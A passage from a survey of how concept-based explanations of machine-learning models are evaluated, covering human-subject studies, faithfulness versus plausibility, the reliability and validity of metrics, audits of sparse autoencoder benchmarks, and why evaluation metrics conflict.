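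Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes in the test. This would help in the duck example. If the test had the five photographs the model gets wrong and five it gets right, a person who thinks the model relies on webbed feet would predict 5 of the 10 outputs correctly, no better than someone without an explanation. A person who knows it relies on the water would predict all 10.

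### Making better decisions

Experiments on decisions have to compare people who see the explanation with people who see only the model's answer, and preferably also with people who work alone. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, included all three groups in two studies with 705 participants in total. Participants sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate in one study and told two species of sparrow apart in the other. Each person judged ten items. The concept bottleneck model (CBM) used six concepts and got eight of the ten items right. For the sparrows, the researchers chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand.

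| Support | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

People did better with concepts than with no support, but concepts did not help significantly more overall than the model's answer alone in either study. People with concepts also did not do much better than the CBM itself, which was right 80% of the time by design.

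There is some evidence that concepts changed how people relied on the model. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw only its answer were correct 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw fixed concepts. A misnamed concept could have this effect too. If the duck model calls a sparrow on a pond a "duck" because of its "webbed feet", a person who sees no webbed feet will probably reject the answer, but they still won't know that the water caused it.

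Most participants who could change the concepts used them sensibly. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concept values and only 5% of the right ones. But about a third of people in each study never changed any. Excluding these participants raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than with the model's answer alone. This comparison is no longer randomized, though, and people who try the controls may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the same kind of participant made no difference for emails, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

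In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people play Blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model. Players agreed with the model on 87% of the moves where they had changed a concept and on 77% of the others, but changing concepts did not make them significantly more accurate. Seeing the concepts did improve accuracy compared with seeing no explanation (p = 0.042), but the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would have missed the usual 0.05 threshold.

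In a second study, 12 people with expertise in dermatology each judged ten skin images, and the model was right on 70% of them. Participants agreed with the model's first answer on 66% of the images where they changed a concept and on 82% of the others. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts brought people's trust closer to the model's true accuracy. But participants may equally have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the model. Accuracy was almost the same for those who changed concepts (78.6%) and those who didn't (78.0%).

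Agreement is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, lists agreement, accuracy and how often people switch their answer as measures of reliance, and treats trust as a separate, subjective measure. The email and sparrow studies asked people whether the CBM could outperform a novice. People who had changed concepts rated it slightly lower than people who saw only its answer. They had probably noticed its mistakes, in which case the lower rating is a good sign.

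Evidence from medicine is growing but weak. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Several studies linked concept-based explanations to better results on subjective and objective measures, while heatmaps more often improved only the subjective ones. They call this research methodologically fragile and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias.

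### Approval and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's approval of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful. They point out that people can judge whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The danger is greatest when an explanation is plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge who reads an explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend may act on factors the model never used.

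Explanations can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false. A plain warning that the answer may be wrong would help them just as much, without giving them false beliefs about the model.

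Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is weaker against simulatability, which they themselves list among the ways to test whether an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model. In such a test, the person serves as the surrogate in Kumar and Ahuja's definition of faithfulness. But people, like the simulators in *ConSim*, also have knowledge that isn't in the explanation, so only the improvement over a group without explanations counts as evidence. The surgeon example shows that even this improvement can come from an explanation that gives away the answer.

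The usual reply to Jacovi and Goldberg is that a faithful explanation still fails if nobody can use it. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but useless to a doctor. The surrogate for 101 classes described earlier needs 505 concept scores, far more than the maximum of 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend. A computer can calculate faithfulness from existing data, but according to *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, establishing usefulness requires people to perform a task. Faithfulness tests are also not a settled standard, because their conclusions can vary with the task and the model, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

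This reply is right, but it doesn't answer the original objection. It shows that faithfulness is not enough, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg claim that human approval cannot substitute for faithfulness. They would probably accept the reply, since they want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful in practice rather than whether it is perfectly faithful. An explanation that people like but nobody has compared with the model hasn't met that standard.

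*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because being convincing is something the explainer wants and not a quality of the explanation. This is a practical concern in public rankings based on preference, where a developer can rise by grounding the concept scores in the right evidence or, with much less work, by giving the same scores more appealing names.

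## Testing the metrics themselves

We know what the "webbed feet" score responds to because the duck model is invented. With a real model, we have no true value for an explanation's faithfulness or readability to check a metric against. Psychologists have the same difficulty with tests of intelligence or personality. They use two partial substitutes from measurement theory, which are repeating a measurement to see whether the result changes and comparing it with other measurements.

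### Reliability and validity

Metric reliability is whether a metric gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. Test-retest reliability is the correlation, over a set of concepts, between two runs of the metric on the same data. Subset consistency is how well the results from different parts of the data agree. Suppose a metric gives four concepts scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on one half of the test photographs, and 2, 1, 4 and 3 on the other half. The correlation between the halves is 0.6. The usual measure of subset consistency is Cronbach's alpha:

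α = J/(J − 1) · [1 − (Var(X₁) + … + Var(X_J)) / Var(X₁ + … + X_J)]

J is the number of subsets, and Xⱼ stands for the scores on subset j. Each half has a variance of 1.25, and the sums (3, 3, 7 and 7) have a variance of 4, so α = 2 × (1 − 2.5/4) = 0.75. The customary minimum for both α and test-retest reliability is 0.9.

A reliable metric can still be useless. For example, counting the letters in a concept's name gives the same result every time but doesn't measure the quality of an explanation. Metric validity is whether a metric measures the property it is named after. Without a true score to compare against, the evidence for validity is indirect. Metrics of the same property should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with metrics of other properties (divergent validity). Suppose four metrics rank four concepts from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

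| Metric | Concept A | Concept B | Concept C | Concept D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, metric 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Faithfulness, metric 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Readability, metric 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Readability, metric 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The two faithfulness metrics agree on five of the six pairs, so τ is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. τ is also 0.67 for the two readability metrics. The four correlations between a faithfulness metric and a readability metric are −0.33, 0, 0 and 0.33. Valid metrics of two unrelated properties should produce this pattern.

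A multitrait-multimethod table shows all such correlations, usually with each metric's own consistency on the diagonal. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which adapts the approach to 56 AI benchmarks, explains that the table can also reveal metrics of different properties that correlate only because they share a method. For example, ratings of readability and faithfulness may agree because the same language model gave both.

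Noise also makes two metrics appear to agree less than they do. If each has a reliability of 0.6, their correlation will be about 0.6 at most, even if they measure exactly the same thing.

### Fourteen metrics on 200 concepts

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, seem to have been the first to apply these checks to metrics for concepts. They sampled 100 single neurons and 100 SAE features from the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and calculated the metrics on ten batches of text totalling about 328,000 tokens.

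The seven faithfulness metrics all change a concept in the activations and measure the effect on the output. Some remove the concept by subtracting the part of the activation vector h that lies along the concept's direction v:

h′ = h − (vᵀh / vᵀv) v

Others move h a tiny step along v. The effect can be the change in the model's training loss, in its probabilities for all possible next tokens, or in its output for the predicted or correct token.

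There were also seven readability metrics. For one, the LLM score, a language model describes a concept from texts that activate it, then predicts the activations from that description. The other six take either the words that activate a concept or the words it makes the model more likely to produce, and measure how closely related those words are. For instance, one SAE feature responded to "north", "west" and "eastern", which are close in meaning.

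Four of the 14 metrics failed. The LLM score had too low a test-retest reliability, probably because language models choose their words partly at random. The other metrics are deterministic, so they pass that test automatically. Two readability metrics based on how often words occur together failed on subset consistency, as did the faithfulness metric that combines a tiny step with the training loss. The threshold of 0.9 is less strict than it sounds, because if the scores vary equally in all ten batches, an average correlation of 0.47 between batches is enough to reach it.

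Three people also rated each concept from 1 to 5. They agreed well (τ between 0.72 and 0.81), whereas any two annotators in CBX-Bench agreed only about half the time when choosing between explanations. Although the LLM score was rejected, its rank correlation with the three people's ratings of the activating words was 0.67, almost as high as the 0.70 of the best automatic metric. Averaging several runs might have made the score reliable enough, but one run already cost about a dollar per concept.

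Among the remaining metrics, faithfulness metrics had an average τ of around 0.5 with one another and between 0.0 and 0.3 with readability metrics. A τ of 0.5 means that two metrics put 75% of pairs of concepts in the same order. A faithfulness metric and a readability metric agree on only 50% to 65% of pairs, where chance is 50%, so keeping the most readable of 10,000 SAE features does little to select the ones that affect the output. Even within readability, the metrics for activating words and for promoted words had correlations below 0.15.

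The agreement among faithfulness metrics is weaker evidence of validity than it looks, because part of it comes from shared methods. Agreement was highest between metrics that changed the activations in the same way or measured the output in the same way. All of these metrics would also fail to detect a misnamed concept, as the faithfulness tests of the duck model did.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that "faithfulness" is an incompletely specified relation between model and explanation, so two metrics may disagree without either being wrong, because they specify it differently. Metrics may also disagree because they are noisy. In *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, one faithfulness metric correlated with others at about 0.5 to 0.65, but two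 had no correlation with the rest. Those two also did not statistically distinguish the explanation methods, which suggests that they were mostly noise.

### Names that are too broad or too narrow

Comparing metrics cannot reveal a fault they all share. Testing a metric on explanations of known quality can help, as in SURF's randomisation check. Oikarinen and colleagues do this for metrics that evaluate the names given to neurons and other units. Their tests use missing labels to represent names that are too narrow and extra labels to represent names that are too broad. Only five of 18 metrics passed these tests.

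The duck model's score is 1 for 51 photographs. The table compares four possible names for what the score responds to, and "overlap" means intersection over union.

| Name | High-scoring photographs that fit the name | Photographs fitting the name that score high | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Duck on water | 94% | 100% | 0.94 |
| Webbed feet | 94% | 96% | 0.91 |
| Bird | 100% | 51% | 0.51 |

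A common way to check a name is to show people the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the name fits. This measures only the first column of percentages, where "bird" scores as high as "water" and higher than "webbed feet". Names that are too narrow do well in the second column, where "duck on water" scores 100%. The overlap identifies the right name, but only if that name is among those tested.

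To reduce labelling, some researchers calculate the correlation on a sample in which half the inputs are those with the highest activations. Oikarinen and colleagues found that ordinary correlation passes both tests, but fails the test with extra labels when calculated on this kind of sample. Oversampling the highest activations brings the metric closer to the first column.

Another test used real units whose correct name is known, such as final-layer neurons, each of which stands for one class. Each metric scored every neuron against every candidate name, and the test measured how well it ranked the correct pairs above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0. Correlation did best (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87) and average precision (0.84). The metric in the first column of percentages scored 0.67. This test doesn't depend on invented data,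 but training gives final-layer neurons their meaning directly, so hidden neurons may be harder to name.

### Eight metrics for sparse autoencoders

Most of the larger tests of metrics concern SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) applied eight metrics to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. One measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and another tests automatic descriptions of features. The rest measure whether features correspond to separate concepts, for example whether removing a few features erases the model's knowledge of biology but no other knowledge.

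The metrics produced different rankings. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn small dictionaries of general features nested inside larger ones, did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity, although several other types reconstructed the activations better. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved reconstruction and automatic descriptions but worsened feature absorption, in which a feature for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because more specific features activate instead.

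Metrics can reasonably produce different rankings if each measures its own property well. But some of these metrics give high scores to features that training has barely shaped. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs often got similar scores for reconstruction and for automatically generated descriptions of their features, whether the language model had been trained or had random weights.

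*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model unchanged but restricted the SAE's training. The researchers either froze the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on automatic descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), probing for concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

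Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on current metrics don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That seems right, but the closest results came mostly from the decoder that could move, and that decoder is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, nearly every useful direction is almost perpendicular to a random starting point. With a completely fixed decoder, the editing score was clearly lower, at 0.57 to 0.62 compared with 0.72 to 0.74.

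### The 2026 audit

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the suite's evaluations, having helped to create the suite.

| Evaluation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | predicts labelled concepts from a few SAE features, on 5 datasets |
| sae-probes | does the same on 113 datasets, with more careful training of the predictors |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | trains a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender, and removes the features for the unwanted one |
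| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | removes the features for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work |
| Automatic interpretation | has a language model describe features and predict from the descriptions which texts activate them |
| RAVEL | edits one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same |

Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so all the variation came from the evaluation. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two SAEs, each evaluated once, must differ by more than about 3.93 × s for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The multiplier is large because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

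| Evaluation | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 features removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

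For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. RAVEL's combined score varies less than either of the two scores it averages, which measure how often the edit works and how well it preserves other facts. Each has a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their errors almost cancel out.

### Scores during training

A useful metric should also distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Chanin trained four SAEs of two types and evaluated them repeatedly during training. When the tests removed 500 features, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even at its standard setting of 10 features.

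The audit treats this as a clear fault in the metric because it assumes that training makes an SAE better. Training does improve reconstruction, which it rewards, but ordinary SAE training doesn't reward keeping concepts separate. Larger dictionaries also did worse on SCR for most types of SAE in the original suite, so a falling score might reflect a real decline in how well the SAE separates concepts.

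Another experiment compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in only one setting, each trained from three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and three came from sae-probes and RAVEL. The average rank correlation between the scores that seemed informative was 0.44 on the first group of SAEs, but only 0.08 on this one. These averages are imprecise because each group had just four SAEs, but they suggest that the metrics agree when SAEs are very different and hardly at all when they differ only by the small design changes that researchers usually compare.

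Chanin also deliberately damaged a working SAE by shuffling its decoder directions. Each feature still responded to the same texts but added the wrong direction when the SAE rebuilt the activations. The scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automatic interpretation changed by at most 0.001, while RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The three unaffected evaluations therefore test only what activates a feature, not what it does to the output.

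### A model with 16,384 known features

None of this shows whether a high score means that an SAE has found the right features. For that, Chanin used the synthetic model that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, had built with 16,384 known features. Each feature is a fixed direction dᵢ in a 768-dimensional space. To make an activation vector, the generator decides which features are active, draws a strength cᵢ for each of them and adds them up:

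a = Σᵢ cᵢ dᵢ + b

where b is a constant vector. About 34 features are active at a time, and some are much more common than others. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form trees, in which a specific feature such as "dog" can be active only if its parent "animal" is, and never together with a sibling such as "bird".

The audit trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each on these vectors and compared them with the known features in two ways. One pairs the SAE's directions with the true ones and averages their cosine similarities. The other uses F1 to measure whether each SAE feature is active at the same times as the true feature it matches best. The table gives rank correlations between these two measures and the benchmark scores.

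| Evaluation | Correlation with match in direction | Correlation with match in activity |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of features | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 features removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |

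Sparse probing, using 16 SAE features at a time, tracked the true directions best, but it stops being informative near its maximum score. Nearly every SAE reached over 99% accuracy on single features, while the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its standard setting did not correlate with the match in direction. Its correlation was 0.42 on features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, where a good metric should show none.

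An artificial SAE that reproduces the 4,096 most common features exactly should come first on every test. On SCR at its standard setting, this SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six metrics. The evidence that sae-probes is valid is indirect, because the synthetic test used its own probing tasks instead of the 113 datasets. Automatic interpretation and RAVEL could not be tested this way because they need real language.

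A metric passed if it followed either measure of truth, which is a lenient test. The two measures can disagree because an SAE that activates too many features may still have the right directions, but its features will be active at the wrong times. So even complete knowledge of the features doesn't yield a single true score for an SAE's quality.

### Whether planted features resemble real ones

The main objection to such tests is that real networks may not work like the synthetic model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be single directions, that real correlations and hierarchies are more complex, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. No one knows how many features a real model has or how much they overlap, so the synthetic model's settings are partly guesses.

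How well a metric scores in the audit can depend on the settings of the synthetic model. The audit used three variants of the model, and SCR's correlation with the match in direction was 0.90 on one and −0.10 on another. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so some of this difference is noise.

One reply is that the synthetic model is an easy case, because its activations are exactly what SAEs assume them to be, sums of a few directions. An SAE that fails here is therefore unlikely to succeed on a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that even the best SAEs they tested detected known features with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for ordinary classifiers trained on the labels. In a harder synthetic test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

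This argument is about SAEs and applies only partly to metrics. A metric that ranks a perfect SAE below 11 imperfect ones is hard to defend, even if the data is unrealistic. But a metric may do well on planted features and still fail on real ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also reply that their synthetic model reproduces what researchers have seen in real SAEs, such as Matryoshka SAEs finding better features despite poor reconstruction. This argument is partly circular, because the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs find better features in real models comes from the SAEBench metrics, including SCR and TPP, which the synthetic model was later used to discredit. Other similarities don't depend on SCR or TPP. For example, ordinary classifiers detect concepts better than SAE features do in both the synthetic model and real models.

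## Why the metrics conflict and remain separate

Even metrics that measured their own properties perfectly would rank explanations differently, because they judge different parts of an explanation against different standards.

| Metric | What it judges | What it compares this with | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy, F1, AUROC | a concept score | concept labels | a label for every concept and test input |
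| Masking or blurring the concept | a concept score | the score for the changed input | the concept's position in each input |
| Completeness | the concept set | the model's accuracy | class labels and the model's outputs |
| Leakage scores | the concept scores | what the true concepts reveal | concept labels, often class labels too |
| Deletion test | the order of the importances | the output after each deletion | access to the activations |
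| SURF | scores and importances together | the outputs for all classes | the model's outputs |
| Causal concept effect | the stated effect of a concept | the output for an edited input | pairs of inputs that differ in one concept |
| Stability | scores or importances | the explanation after a small change or a new run | changed inputs or repeated runs |
| Readability | a concept | people's judgement of its examples | people |
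| Preference | a whole explanation | people's opinions | people |
| Simulatability | a whole explanation | the model's outputs | people and the model's outputs |

Completeness, deletion tests, SURF and stability do not use the names of the concepts, so an explanation can pass all four without any evidence that its scores reflect the named concepts. Concept accuracy does test the named concepts, but its formula includes neither their importances nor the model's final output.

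Two metrics of the same property can also ask different questions. Sufficiency is the drop in the output when only the features named in an explanation remain, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are missing, so a large drop is good. Suppose a model's score for "duck" is

s = 0.6 × max(feet, bill) + 0.4 × wings

and a photograph shows all three features, which makes the score 1.

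| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feet | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wings | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

"Feet" is the better explanation by sufficiency and "wings" by comprehensiveness, and neither result is a measurement error. The feet alone produce more of the score than the wings alone do, but removing the feet lowers the score less because the bill can make up for them.

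*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that such reversals can occur between any two of three common faithfulness metrics. The proof covers explanations made of input features, but the same arithmetic applies to concept scores. More data would not resolve the reversals, so someone has to decide what the explanation is supposed to show. Even a legal rule may leave that decision open. American lenders who refuse credit must state their principal reasons, but the official guidance lets them compare the applicant either with applicants who barely passed or with all applicants. The two comparisons might give different reasons, such as income and credit history.

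Inconsistent names make the differences between metrics harder to see. In the survey by Poeta and colleagues, "completeness" can mean how well the concept scores predict the model's output or how well a concept covers one class. One method uses "faithfulness" to mean how well its concepts predict the true label, which may differ from the model's output. Conversely, "concept error" and "explanation error" both mean the distance between predicted and true concepts.

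### Too few concepts

Concept accuracy seems to conflict with completeness when the concept set leaves out something the model uses. If the model gives different outputs for some inputs with identical concept labels, and the concept scores contain only what the labels record, then any function of the scores must give those inputs the same output. It therefore can't match the model on all of them.

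The highest accuracy such a function can reach is

Σ_c max_y P(c, y)

where c runs over the combinations of concepts and y over the classes. In the example of 256 classes of faces and six yes-or-no concepts, there are 64 combinations, and each can be assigned to only one class. If the classes were equally common, accuracy could not exceed 64/256, or 25%, and the concepts' completeness for a perfect model would be at most about 0.25.

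This follows necessarily from the premises, but concept accuracy doesn't test the premise about what the scores contain. A model can have 100% concept accuracy and a completeness of 1 if the exact values of its scores carry the missing information. The incompatibility is therefore between completeness and the absence of leakage. Accuracy seems to be involved only because people assume that an accurate score contains no information beyond its concept.

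Sinha and Zhang describe a proposal that leakage arises because the bottleneck is too small, and that it can be avoided by adding concepts that the model learns without labels. The scores for the named concepts are then less likely to leak information, but users have to work out what the new concepts mean.

### Too many concepts

Adding a concept can't make the best possible prediction from the concept scores worse, because the prediction function doesn't have to use the new score. But people in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues missed more of the concepts present as the list grew, so beyond some length, greater completeness makes an explanation harder to use. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, suggest that completeness and compactness might be direct opposites.

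But length is a poor measure of readability. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that detects whether a picture contains "sun or dog" with a single concept that responds to both. Two separate concepts would be easier to understand. In other cases, merging concepts can help if the result has a natural meaning. The Sudoku model used 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, but "all rows are correct", "all columns are correct" and "all blocks are correct" would determine the answer just as well.

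People may not need the whole list for every decision either. One faulty row is enough to explain why a board is invalid, but showing that a board is valid takes most of the original concepts. The conflict is therefore unavoidable only if the concepts are fixed and a decision depends on more of them than a person can follow. Otherwise, it comes from showing the same long list for every decision.

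### Unstable models

Suppose a tiny change turns the input x into x′ and changes the model's output by D. If a surrogate s can rebuild both outputs from the explanations E(x) and E(x′) with an error of at most ε, then

|s(E(x)) − s(E(x′))| ≥ D − 2ε

For example, suppose faint noise lowers the probability of "duck" from 0.9 to 0.1 and the surrogate is never wrong by more than 0.1. Its outputs for the clean and noisy inputs must then differ by at least 0.6, so the two explanations cannot be the same. It follows from the definitions alone that a perfectly stable explanation of an unstable model must be unfaithful.

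Nauta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring similar explanations only where the model's response is nearly identical. If "response" means the output, this condition is too weak. Sinha and Zhang describe attacks on CBMs that make small changes to the input to add or remove concepts without changing the predicted class. An explanation that reports the new concept scores would fail the stability test, even though the model used those scores. A fair test would require similar explanations only when the computation behind the output is also similar, but that similarity is much harder to check.

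When explanations are unstable because the model is unstable, the remedy is to change the model. Nauta and Seifert discuss ProtoPNet, which classifies a picture by comparing its patches with learned example patches, called prototypes. Image compression and imperceptible noise drastically lowered its similarity scores. Training on altered pictures made the scores more stable but somewhat reduced classification accuracy. Because the scores are part of the model, this training made the model itself more stable, so its explanations could be both stable and faithful.

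This conflict doesn't arise when only the explanation method is unstable. SAEs trained from different seeds can give different explanations of the same language model, and making those explanations consistent need not make them less faithful.

### Unfamiliar reasons

People tend to approve of reasons they would give themselves. A faithful explanation gives the model's reasons, so if those are strange, a false explanation with familiar reasons may win more approval. Nauta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow describes the classifier correctly, but it would score poorly on a test that measures how well explanations highlight the animal.

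This conflict depends on what people know when they judge an explanation, so it is not logically necessary. Someone who has seen the classifier call several huskies in the snow "wolf" may well prefer the explanation "snow". The annotators in CBX-Bench had no chance to learn from such mistakes. The conflict therefore comes partly from how researchers currently ask people for approval.

Better information might not remove it entirely. In one study that Nauta and Seifert describe, people's ratings of explanations did not predict how well they could anticipate the model's behaviour. In another, people rated their understanding between "fair" and "good", but correctly predicted only 43% to 48% of the model's outputs when the model was right and 33% to 36% when it was wrong.

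### General frameworks

Several general frameworks for evaluating explanations bring different metrics together. The best known is Co-12, a list of twelve properties that Nauta and colleagues drew from the literature. It includes correctness (their word for faithfulness), completeness, consistency between runs, continuity under small changes, compactness, and coherence with what people already believe. They recommend measuring as many of the twelve as possible and justifying any trade-offs. Researchers still use the list, for example in *EXCODER* (2026), which evaluates explanations of time-series classifiers.

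Co-12 organises metrics, but its users still have to decide what counts as a good result, which can be hard with concepts. In one Co-12 test, an explanation scores well if a separate model can predict the correct class from it. Nauta and Seifert suggest training a linear classifier on prototype scores to test this. Saralajew and colleagues did much the same with concept scores from CUB, but to look for species information that the concepts did not account for. High accuracy is therefore a good result in the first test but may indicate leakage in the second. The right interpretation depends on how much the named concepts should reveal about the class.

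Tests of individual concepts also have gaps. One test checks whether the ten image patches most similar to a prototype show the same labelled body part. On CUB, a model called PIP-Net scored up to 93%. Nauta and Seifert warn that a prototype may represent a meaningful colour or texture that nobody labelled. The test also covers only the strongest matches, so it can miss a prototype's weaker responses to many other things.

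*Quantus* (2023) is an open-source toolkit for running such metrics. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) report in *From Confusion to Clarity* that it has 37 metrics, but that most apply only to methods that assign importance to input features. Only three are for prototypes, and these focus on images. *DeepFaith* (2025) expresses ten metrics in a common mathematical form, but all ten measure the faithfulness of feature importances.

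Monke and colleagues built a benchmark for prototypes, but they could score only seven of the twelve Co-12 properties automatically. Coherence and relevance to the user would have required human studies, and they considered the other three either not applicable or the same for all the models they wanted to compare. They added two properties, including how well the prototypes represent the data. The benchmark averages its scores into a total, which can hide a serious failure. If all nine properties count equally, an explanation that scores 0 on one and 1 on the rest gets 0.89.

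*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) compares explanations on computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the software can redraw it with any of these parts removed. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the deletions do not give the model unfamiliar inputs. The researchers convert each explanation into importance scores for the five parts so that they can compare different kinds of explanation. They measure completeness, correctness and whether explanations for different classes differ, but they do not measure stability.

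This conversion may fail to reveal a misnamed concept. If an analyst relied on the name of the duck model's "webbed feet" concept and assigned high importance to the feet, removing the feet would expose the mistake. But if the analyst first looked for the pixels that affect the score, they would assign the importance to the water. Removing the water would confirm that importance, and the wrong name would go unnoticed. Concepts such as "brown" or "long" are also hard to express as the importance of a removable part.

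Another test in the same study is more relevant to evaluating concepts. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched with prototypes. Only 51% touched the same body part as the prototype, and 26.3% touched no part of the bird. Hesse and colleagues also report an average over their three main properties, but doubt that any single score is enough to compare methods.

### Why the metrics remain separate

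Mollapour and colleagues cite only one reference for their complaint that researchers measure these properties separately, but there is better support for it. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explanation methods of any kind. About 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and roughly 40% of those tested only one property. These figures are old and not specific to concept-based explanations, but Kumar and Ahuja's list of incompatible faithfulness tests shows a similar pattern there.

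A common explanation is the lack of a ground truth. Hesse and colleagues point out that only the model itself gives a perfect account of its computation, and the model is too complex to understand. Any reference explanation has to simplify it, and theirs assumes that each body part contributes separately. Without a ground truth, it is hard to say which metric is right, but researchers can still report several imperfect metrics together.

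Scarce labels are a more practical obstacle. Poeta and colleagues note that labelling C concepts in N inputs can require C × N annotations. For the 312 attributes and 11,788 photographs in CUB, that is about 3.7 million annotations. Labelling each attribute once per species would take only 62,400, but a model can match those labels just by recognising the species.

Human studies are expensive too, and Poeta and colleagues add that the results can depend on how researchers word the questions and design the interface. Only 14 of the 40 concept methods in their tables had a human evaluation. In the broader review by Nauta and colleagues, 22% of the papers tested explanations on people, and 23% of those studies involved subject experts, or about 5% of all the papers.

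Average concept accuracy also cannot be compared between models that use different concept sets, such as 112 bird attributes and 500 phrases from a language model. Completeness and SURF can compare such models because they ignore the concepts' names. Different concept sets are therefore a problem mainly when researchers want to check whether the names are right.

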